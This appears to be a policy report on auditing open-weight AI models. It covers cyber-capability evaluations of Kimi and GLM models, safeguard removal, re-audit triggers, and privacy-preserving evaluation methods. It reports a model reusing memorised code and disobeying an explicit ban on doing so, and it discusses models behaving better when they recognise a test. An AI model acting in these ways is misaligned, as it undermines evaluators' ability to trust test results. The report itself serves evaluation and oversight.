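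Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field a month earlier. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the last milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a long attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

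One success in ten attempts proves that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from well under 1% to about 45%. An attacker could also try more than ten times. If the true rate were 10% and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

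The simulation is easier than many real attacks because it has no active defenders, it does not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure an attack could succeed. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. For the comparison, the US models ran without the system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, that their public versions have. The 44-point difference on ExploitBench therefore measures the models' capabilities. The difference in what the public can get from them is probably smaller, because the closed services block some of the same requests.

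Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Outsiders could then run the model on their own machines, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports one such test. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks. Of the open-weight models Irregular had tested, it was the first to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with several dependent stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark.

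Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real software, but completed none of them. These results agree with the government assessment. The model could sometimes sustain a long attack but was much less reliable than the best closed models.

### Earlier US evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

After evaluating several DeepSeek models earlier in 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The scores below, which CAISI published in December 2025, are the percentages of tasks each model completed. CVE-Bench uses known software flaws, and Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions.

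| Model | Type | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | Open-weight | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A single test is a poor basis for ranking models. In the table, Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by eight points on CVE-Bench but scored nearly ten points lower on Cybench.

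The evaluation also covered censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% for its answers in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of this behaviour.

### Did the US institute stop publishing?

In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order. In a letter of 30 June released by his office (2026), Senator Budd urged the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

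CAISI continued to publish some assessments. NIST's list of its work includes later ones of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.AI's market value as of 17 July, so it evidently came out later than dated. The GLM-5.3 assessment followed on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released.

All three reports are about Chinese open-weight models and include American models only for comparison. It is hard to tell how much the reported order explains this pattern, because CAISI had also concentrated on Chinese models in the year before the order. The newest documents on the list, which call the unit CAISSI, are general guidance. One is a draft on how to measure "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what people can do.

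The reported pause therefore did not end public testing of the strongest Chinese open models. US open models may get less scrutiny. If MacCarthy is right that the federal pre-release review leaves out open models, a US developer could publish weights without either a confidential government review or a public report.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Closed models usually reach a new level of hacking ability first. The delay before an open model catches up gives defenders time to fix their systems with the help of closed models. UK AISI estimates this delay by finding an earlier closed model with results similar to the open model's and counting the months between their releases.

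UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

The estimate applies only to the best open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones, a simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. UK AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

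CAISI's results were similar. Its GLM-5.2 report found that the model's cyber capabilities matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that its overall capabilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network.

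The risk from open models can grow even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. When open models make the same jump a few months later, many more people gain a much more powerful tool at once.

UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts might make up for some of a model's unreliability, but they would not help with a step it can never complete.

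The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot may have trained it on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. A US official has accused Moonshot of copying a Claude model in this way. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation without the training data, but the uneven results are a good reason not to infer a model's hacking ability from its general scores.

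### Why a finding ages

A released model's measured ability can change even though its weights do not. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month, possibly because the testers set it up differently. CAISI also found that scores on mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommended.

A difference of three points may not matter much, but software that lets a model use tools, check its work and recover from mistakes can make a larger one. A finding that a model "cannot" complete an attack means only that it did not do so with the tools, prompts and budget the auditors gave it. Someone may later build better tools for the same weights.

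Further training can make a finding outdated even faster. Z.AI created GLM-5.3 by further training the base model of GLM-5.2. The Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

Z.AI has more money and expertise than most people who create derivatives. But a specialist team with less of both could still improve a model substantially in one narrow area, so auditors can learn little about the most dangerous derivative by testing the original. Findings about safeguards are no more durable, because a new fine-tuning method might defeat a safeguard that resisted every earlier attack.

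The tests also become less reliable over time. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to its success. Sometimes the code provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made.

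The model broke no rules in that test, but its score partly measured how familiar it was with the code. Cutting off the internet does not solve this, because the code is already in the weights. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so. An auditor who checked only the final answers would have missed both problems.

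A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A released model cannot learn to do this later, because its weights do not change. But developers may train the next version, or a derivative, on text that includes published tests and discussions of them. An auditor who reuses an old test on a new model should therefore expect the test to be less reliable, and should add private tasks that look like ordinary work.

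Findings that compare a model with its rivals go out of date fastest. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. An auditor who cleared a model because it was no more dangerous than its rivals would have had to revisit the comparison almost every month.

### What should trigger a new audit?

Auditors cannot repeat every test whenever someone uploads a modified model, so they need to decide in advance which changes matter. The following triggers would cover the main ways in which findings age:

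| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes new weights, even from the same base model | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| A derivative receives specialist training in a dangerous field | Its capabilities in that field, compared with the original |
| Someone publishes a more effective way to fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards | The results of earlier tampering evaluations |
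| Better tools or much lower prices allow longer attempts | Long tasks that the model previously failed |
| The model appears to have memorised or recognised a test | The same ability, with new private tasks |
| The model or a derivative causes a serious incident | The behaviour involved, on the exact version that caused it |

Download counts can help auditors set priorities, but only for some risks. Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period. The more popular model deserves attention first if the concern is bad medical advice to ordinary users. But one download by the wrong person is enough to create a biological weapons risk, so a dangerous derivative deserves an audit however few people use it.

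Auditors can also help readers judge whether a finding still holds by stating the limits of their tests. For example, if they report that a model failed a task within 100 million tokens using certain tools, readers can tell when a cheaper service or a better tool has made that result out of date. Readers can't do this if the auditors report only that the model is safe.

### Tracing derivatives and reporting flaws

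When auditors find a fault in an open model, its derivatives may share it. Hosting sites can ask uploaders to name a model's parent, but some uploaders will leave this out or lie. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes two technical methods that can help identify the parent. One is to study a model's "heritage" by looking for signs that it descends from another model. The other is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the developer puts into the weights before release.

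To trace a model's ancestry, an investigator might compare its weights directly with another model's. Light fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so two models with the same design and very similar weights almost certainly share an ancestor. Heavier training or merging makes the resemblance harder to detect. UK AISI says that people can evade such methods with some effort, but compares them to fingerprinting, which helps the police even though criminals can wear gloves. It expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting platforms to adopt these methods.

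Licences can make large commercial uses of open models easier to recognise. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires branding on products above certain user or revenue thresholds. This requirement does not apply to a company's internal use, and it does not help to find someone who ignores the licence.

Once auditors know which models may be affected, they need to tell the people who can act. With a closed model, one report to the developer can lead to a fix for every user. With an open model, the developer can correct the next version, a hosting site can attach a warning or remove the files, and companies that run the model for customers can add a filter or switch versions.

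A useful flaw report has to identify the exact model files and settings tested. CAISI, for example, tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.AI seemed to serve that version to users, and warned that tests through online services might give different results. If a report included these details and a short test for the flaw, the maker of a derivative model could check whether the model had inherited the flaw.

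Deciding how much to publish about a flaw in an open model is hard. Security researchers often keep a software flaw private until the owner has repaired it, but no repair will ever reach every copy of an open model. Publishing the full details helps attackers for as long as people use unrepaired copies, but if auditors say nothing, companies may keep using a faulty model. A reasonable compromise is to announce the flaw and the affected versions, and to give dangerous details only to developers, hosts and companies that need them to defend against attacks.

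Stopping downloads can still slow the spread of a dangerous model, according to UK AISI, and a safer replacement gives most users a reason to switch. A replacement works best against faults that users want to avoid. Someone who downloaded the old model because it helps with cyberattacks will probably keep it.

### If safeguards can be removed, why audit?

MacCarthy discusses a common argument against including open models in government safety reviews. An evaluator may find a model reasonably safe, but a malicious user can then remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The review seems to have achieved nothing, because the dangerous model is not the one the evaluator tested.

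MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training another model on their output). MacCarthy argues that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out, and adds that open models, like closed ones, pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use.

The comparison with closed models is the weaker part of this reply. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can monitor its customers and cut them off, but nobody can do this to someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home. Distillation also takes much more work than removing refusals from downloaded weights.

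An audit of an open model as released is useful for most people who run it, because they don't want to remove its safeguards. The audit can show, for instance, whether the model encourages a suicidal user or ignores a company's restrictions. UK AISI says that even filters that users can easily disable can protect against accidents and unskilled misuse, and give companies something to build into their products.

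Tampering evaluations can test what determined attackers could do with a model, but the evidence above doesn't show that other audits can. UK AISI calls these evaluations a crucial step for open-weight releases. An attacker gains little by removing a model's refusals if the test finds little dangerous capability, but if it finds a lot, a high refusal rate is no reason to publish the weights.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on refusal tests, but it doesn't justify rejecting audits. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get past its refusals. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require similar skills but don't state a malicious purpose.

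CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 never refused the exploit tasks, so refusals probably did little to lower its score on them. It did decline some sensitive biology questions, and CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't show how much accurate help an unrestricted version would give.

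MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a safety review. Critics answer that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that many people depend on sites like Hugging Face or on large cloud companies, which the US can regulate. This argument is plausible for a model with trillions of parameters, which few people can run at home, but much less so for a small one.

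### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond existing models and tools. Measuring it makes sense because even a model that is dangerous without its safeguards may add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere, in which case withholding the model would prevent little harm.

As with Inkling, the problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2%, and a rule allows developers to publish any model that adds less than 0.5 percentage points. If eight developers publish models one after another and each model adds 0.3 points, the chance rises to 4.4%. These figures are invented, but any small increases would add up in the same way.

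| Release | Risk before | Risk added | Risk after | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0% | 0.3 points | 2.3% | 0.3 points |
| 4th | 2.9% | 0.3 points | 3.2% | 1.2 points |
| 8th | 4.1% | 0.3 points | 4.4% | 2.4 points |

The risk more than doubled even though every developer followed the rule. A second limit, on the total increase from a fixed starting point, would prevent this. If that limit were one percentage point, the first three models could go ahead, but the fourth would have to wait until better defences had lowered the risk.

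Open models' ExploitBench scores rose similarly in the summer of 2026, but in larger steps. By Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 had a month earlier, and 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, the best open model of two months earlier. These scores measure ability, not the chance of an attack, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

A fair estimate of risk must also count the protection that open models provide. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading US models could not help with the investigation because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. If defenders use a new model to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, its release could lower the total risk. Auditors would need evidence that this is happening, because finding a flaw does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

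A single developer is badly placed to track the cumulative risk, because it may not have fine-tuned its competitors' models and has an interest in choosing a high baseline. Government institutes that run the same tests on each major release are better suited, provided they keep older results comparable when they introduce harder tests.

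## How can auditors inspect confidential components without receiving copies?

A developer that refuses to hand over its training data or unreleased weights may still let outsiders examine them under controlled conditions, which is called structured access. Auditors might visit the developer's offices, send analyses for the developer to run, use an isolated computer that neither side can look into, or receive a mathematical proof. These arrangements all protect the developer's secrets, but auditors also have information to keep from the developer.

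### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes each side as having one set of information it wants to keep private and another it requires from the other side. A privacy problem exists if one side requires something the other wants to keep private, and the problem is mutual if this is true in both directions.

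Developers want to protect unreleased weights, training methods and data, and auditors want to protect their test questions. A developer that records the questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves. The scoring method may also need to stay secret. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. If the company had known less about the test, the software might not have recognised it.

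The developer wants to know that the auditors are staying within agreed limits and keeping its information secure. The simplest way to check is to watch them work, but this can reveal the auditors' tests to the developer.

Most outside evaluators of closed models query them through the developer's online service, so the developer can see every question. Some developers promise not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

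Auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer can also miss problems. After one audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access and better documentation could provide many of the same benefits without compromising the auditors' independence.

Auditors of a released open-weight model can keep their questions secret by running the model on their own computers. Confidentiality still conflicts with auditors' access to the training data, which may never be made public, and to the weights in the weeks before release.

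### Supervised work on the developer's premises

In the oldest arrangement, which needs no special technology, the developer vets the auditors, has them sign a confidentiality agreement and lets them work on its computers. They can read files and run analyses but cannot copy anything out, and the developer logs their sessions and checks any notes they take away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the UK defence think tank RUSI, recommends several of these controls, including personnel screening, session logs and "no-export environments".

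An auditor who can browse the data may notice a problem that nobody thought to search for. Bucknall and colleagues argue that asking whether a dataset contains a particular item may reveal a copyright violation, but is probably not enough for an open-ended search for harmful content.

Visits take a lot of staff time and give the auditors little privacy. The logs that protect the developer also record the auditors' searches, so a secret benchmark would not stay secret for long. The developer chooses which files to put on the computer, and the auditors may be unable to tell whether any are missing.

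Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the auditor's material and pass on only what each needs. This would solve much of the problem without new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both would have to trust the intermediary.

### Interfaces that run approved analyses

Auditors can also write a program for the developer to run on the confidential data. The developer first gives them a mock dataset with the same format as the real one but invented contents, which they use to write and test the program. The developer then checks that the program will not copy out confidential records, runs it on the real data and returns only the agreed result, such as the number of documents that contain medical records. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, manages this kind of exchange.

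The auditors can work remotely and repeat the same analysis on a later version of the data. But if the developer reads every program the auditors submit before approving it, the developer learns what they are looking for.

Results can also reveal more than they seem to. Suppose an auditor asks how many records mention a certain illness, then asks again but excludes one named person. If the count falls by one, that person's record mentions the illness. Hurel and colleagues suggest differential privacy as one control for protecting data. It adds random noise to results so that no single record affects them much. This works well for averages over millions of documents but not for finding a single dangerous document, which requires an exact answer.

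The auditors must also trust that the developer ran their program unchanged on the real dataset. Secure enclaves can prove which program ran, but not that the dataset was complete.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash, a short code that identifies the software inside, and signs it with a key derived from the secret. The signed record is an attestation. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the attestation came from a genuine chip, and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

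Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test a model while hiding the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. One side rents the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other special powers.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code, all over encrypted connections.
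4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to whoever should receive them, and shuts down.

In step 4, each side may want to hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. The procedure allows this if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two grids of numbers.

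OpenMined tried an earlier version in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. In place of confidential material, the pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The evaluator could see the model's architecture.

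*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test with real confidential material. The non-profit AVERI tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private questions about harmful content.

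The pilot was a significant advance, but it did not fully meet its design. Google's engineers found it too hard to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source code to check that the hash matched, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The most serious weakness is that an enclave's security depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against its users. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the model's developer, so the evaluators had to place extra trust in the company they were hiding their questions from. A later pilot could avoid this by using another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

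#### How much slower and more expensive is it?

Two papers have measured the overhead of private testing on models that anyone can download. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) used graphics processors (GPUs), which most people use to run large models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a type of enclave that supported only ordinary processors (CPUs).

| Method | Model | Without protection | With protection | Increase |
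|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU enclave (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 0.0530 seconds per question | 0.0535 seconds | About 1% |
| CPU enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | $2.61 per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | 2.2 times |
| Secure multi-party computation (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 0.0530 seconds per question | 12.3 seconds | About 230 times |

An ordinary GPU ran an uncompressed version of the same model for $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so the CPU enclave cost about 48 times as much. Most of that difference came from using CPUs. In a GPU enclave, encryption adds little to the cost.

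In secure multi-party computation, the two sides' computers exchange encrypted messages and compute the result together, so neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer. It is much slower, and the computers would have to exchange about 199 terabytes of data to test Llama 2 7B on 5,153 questions.

Model size is a bigger obstacle for enclaves than speed. The largest open models need many GPUs at once, but the Gemini pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many GPUs as the next step. Tampering evaluations would also require training the model inside the enclave, and both pilots only involved querying models.

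#### How enclaves fail

An attestation covers only what the chip measured. The security company Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages in enclaves, and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the system loaded some settings after the chip took its measurement. A malicious insider could have used these settings to run harmful code while the attestation still appeared valid. Attestations also included no proof of when the chip made them, so someone who broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

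Meta fixed the serious problems before launch. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of enclaves, but expects other systems to have similar flaws. An auditor with a valuable set of secret questions should therefore have a security specialist review the enclave before uploading the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any special hardware.

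*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) applies this to the question of whether a certain text was probably in a model's training data. The model gives a probability to each token in the text, and the method adds up the logarithms for the *k* least likely tokens:

Score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so a score above a chosen threshold suggests that the text was in the data. The proof reveals only whether the score passed the threshold. This proof is unnecessary for open-weight models because anyone can compute the score from the public weights.

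The score is also only statistical evidence, and a low score does not prove that a text was absent from the training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a separate test for absence. Proofs about the training data itself would be more useful for open models.

The main drawback is computing time. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. A proof also shows only that the developer did the calculation correctly on the committed inputs, so it will be valid even if those inputs are incomplete. In the two proposals for zero-knowledge audits that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer can see the whole audit.

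### Example: did the training data contain the test?

Suppose an auditor suspects that some of its 1,000 unpublished benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data. If the auditor wants to keep the questions from the developer, and the developer wants to keep the data from the auditor, they can use private set intersection, which *Federated Analytics* (2023) defines as computing what several parties' sets have in common "and nothing beyond that".

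Exchanging ordinary hashes of the text would not be safe. If the developer sent hashes of its data, the auditor could test any number of other texts against them. If the auditor sent hashes of the questions, the developer could look for matching text in its own files or on the internet. One common solution adds a secret number on each side:

1. Both sides cut their text into pieces of 50 tokens and use the same function *h* to turn each piece into a number.
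2. The auditor chooses a secret number *a*, and the developer chooses a secret number *b*.
3. The auditor sends *h*(*x*)ᵃ for each piece *x* of the questions. The developer raises each number to the power *b* and returns *h*(*x*)ᵃᵇ.
4. The developer sends *h*(*y*)ᵇ for each piece *y* of the training data, in random order. The auditor raises each number to the power *a* to get *h*(*y*)ᵃᵇ.
5. The auditor looks for numbers that appear in both lists. If *x* and *y* are the same text, their numbers are the same too, because it makes no difference which power comes first.

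Both sides do these calculations in a number system that makes it practically impossible to recover the secrets or the text from the results. The auditor learns which questions share a piece with the training data and roughly how large the data is. The developer learns only how many pieces the auditor tested. If the developer shuffles the numbers it returns in step 3, the auditor learns only how many pieces match, not which questions they came from.

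If each question has 120 tokens, it contains 71 overlapping pieces, and the whole benchmark contains 71,000. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains nearly 10 trillion overlapping pieces. At 32 bytes per piece, the developer would have to send about 320 terabytes. The developer could reduce this to 6.4 terabytes by using only one piece for every 50 tokens.

This shortcut makes the check less reliable. A question with fewer than 50 tokens can never match on its own, and a copied question is certain to contain one of the developer's pieces only if it has at least 99 tokens. Shorter pieces would catch more copied questions but would also match ordinary phrases more often.

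Suppose 63 of the 1,000 questions match. The auditor of an open model can then run it on those 63 and on the other 937 and compare the scores. If the model does much better on the matching questions, it may have memorised them, or they may just be easier.

#### Paraphrases and missing data

Changing one word in every 50 tokens, or translating the text, is enough to prevent a match. Rajore and colleagues note that some multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and that a model trained on the English version may carry the answers over to other languages.

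*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) develops a way to match items that are similar but not identical. To find paraphrases this way, both sides would first have to convert their text into numbers that are close together when the meanings are. They could also put both texts into an enclave and have a language model compare them. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), such a system, using an 8-billion-parameter model, scored about 0.67 out of 1 at finding what two private sets had in common. Both missed and false matches lower this score, so the system can help find suspicious cases but cannot show that a dataset has none.

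An incomplete dataset is harder to deal with, because the method compares only the files the developer supplies. The developer does not know the questions, so it cannot delete just the matching passages, but it could leave out an entire source, such as the fine-tuning data.

Auditors can use the public weights to partly check whether the supplied dataset is complete. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that the dataset doesn't contain, the dataset is probably incomplete. Before the comparison, the auditor can collect distinctive passages that the model reproduces and include them among the questions. This only works for texts the model has memorised, but the developer would not know which passages to expect.

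#### Publishing a searchable fingerprint

A developer can also let outsiders do this kind of check without its help. *Data Portraits* (2023) proposes that developers publish a compact record that people can use to test whether the training data contains a given text. The record is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each piece of training text, a set of hash functions picks several positions and changes those bits to 1. To test a new piece, an outsider uses the same functions to find its positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is still 0, the piece was never added, and if all are 1, it probably was, though other pieces may have set the same bits.

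The developers of the open coding model StarCoder made such a record from 50-character pieces of its training data. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the record takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the data's size. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) used the same method to check whether another set of training code contained examples of bugs and their fixes.

An auditor who can download the record can check secret questions against it without revealing them. But authors and publishers can also use it to look for their work, so a developer worried about copyright may prefer private set intersection, which lets it limit who tests the data and how much. Both methods handle paraphrases and missing data poorly.

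### Is the audited model the released one?

Auditors who test a model before release need to know whether the public gets the same one. To make this possible to check, they compute a hash of the weight files during the audit and include it in their report. After release, anyone can compute the hash of the downloaded files and compare it with the one in the report. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, so if the hashes match, the weights are the same for all practical purposes.

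A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model further or may only have saved the same weights in a different file format. Auditors should agree on the format in advance and hash the files that contain the model's settings and its rules for splitting text into tokens. If the weights have changed, a hash cannot show by how much, so the auditors would have to compare the two versions or repeat some of their tests.

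Schnabl and colleagues' system lets auditors test a model without receiving its weights. An enclave computes hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, signs them together with the result, and publishes this record in a public log. The developer cannot later attach a good result to a different model, because the hashes would not match.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave, so they added a step that links the compressed copy to the original. An enclave receives the full model, compresses it, and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions. This proves where the compressed copy came from, but not that the two versions behave alike. In their tests, the compressed version scored 51% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 59% for the original.

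Auditors who could only query the model through the developer's online service have no hash to compare. They can instead save the prompts, settings and word probabilities from their tests and check whether the public weights give nearly the same probabilities. This would expose a substantially different model but might miss a small change that affects only certain prompts.

#### Did this dataset produce these weights?

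A hash of a dataset can prove that a developer has not changed the files since publishing the hash, but not that the developer trained the model on those files or used no other data. The most direct test would be to repeat the training, but this would cost about as much as the original run. Even an exact repeat of the procedure may not produce identical weights, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded.

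If the developer kept enough checkpoints, auditors could repeat parts of the training rather than all of it. They would start from one checkpoint, train on the data the developer says came next, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. But if the developer used undeclared data in two of 200 stretches between checkpoints, an auditor who repeats ten stretches at random has only about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two.

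Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle verify a whole training run without revealing the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) propose ways to link a language model to declared data, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make proofs of training more efficient. It is more realistic to prove how a model was fine-tuned on a small dataset than how it was pretrained on trillions of tokens, but a proof of fine-tuning alone would not show what went into the original model.

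### Which arrangements are useful for open models?

The RUSI paper is one of the most detailed guides to secure access for auditors, but it covers only closed models. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025, consulted 39 experts, and had support from Google. They rate how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft or accidental leaks.

Their ratings for access to weights apply to an open model only until its release, but their ratings for training data still apply afterward. They see a high risk that access to this data could help someone rebuild the model's capabilities, or that sensitive data could leak by accident.

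Open developers therefore have less reason than closed ones to build an enclave for the weights. If a company will publish the weights in three weeks, it can lend auditors a copy under a strict contract, which lets them fine-tune the model and keep their questions secret. An enclave makes more sense if the developer might cancel the release, or if auditors want to test a more dangerous variant that the developer will never publish.

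Auditors will probably need more than one arrangement to inspect the training data. Private set intersection works for narrow questions about known texts, approved analyses work for statistics about the whole dataset, and a supervised visit is better for finding unexpected problems. Enclaves can make the first two methods more trustworthy by proving which program ran.

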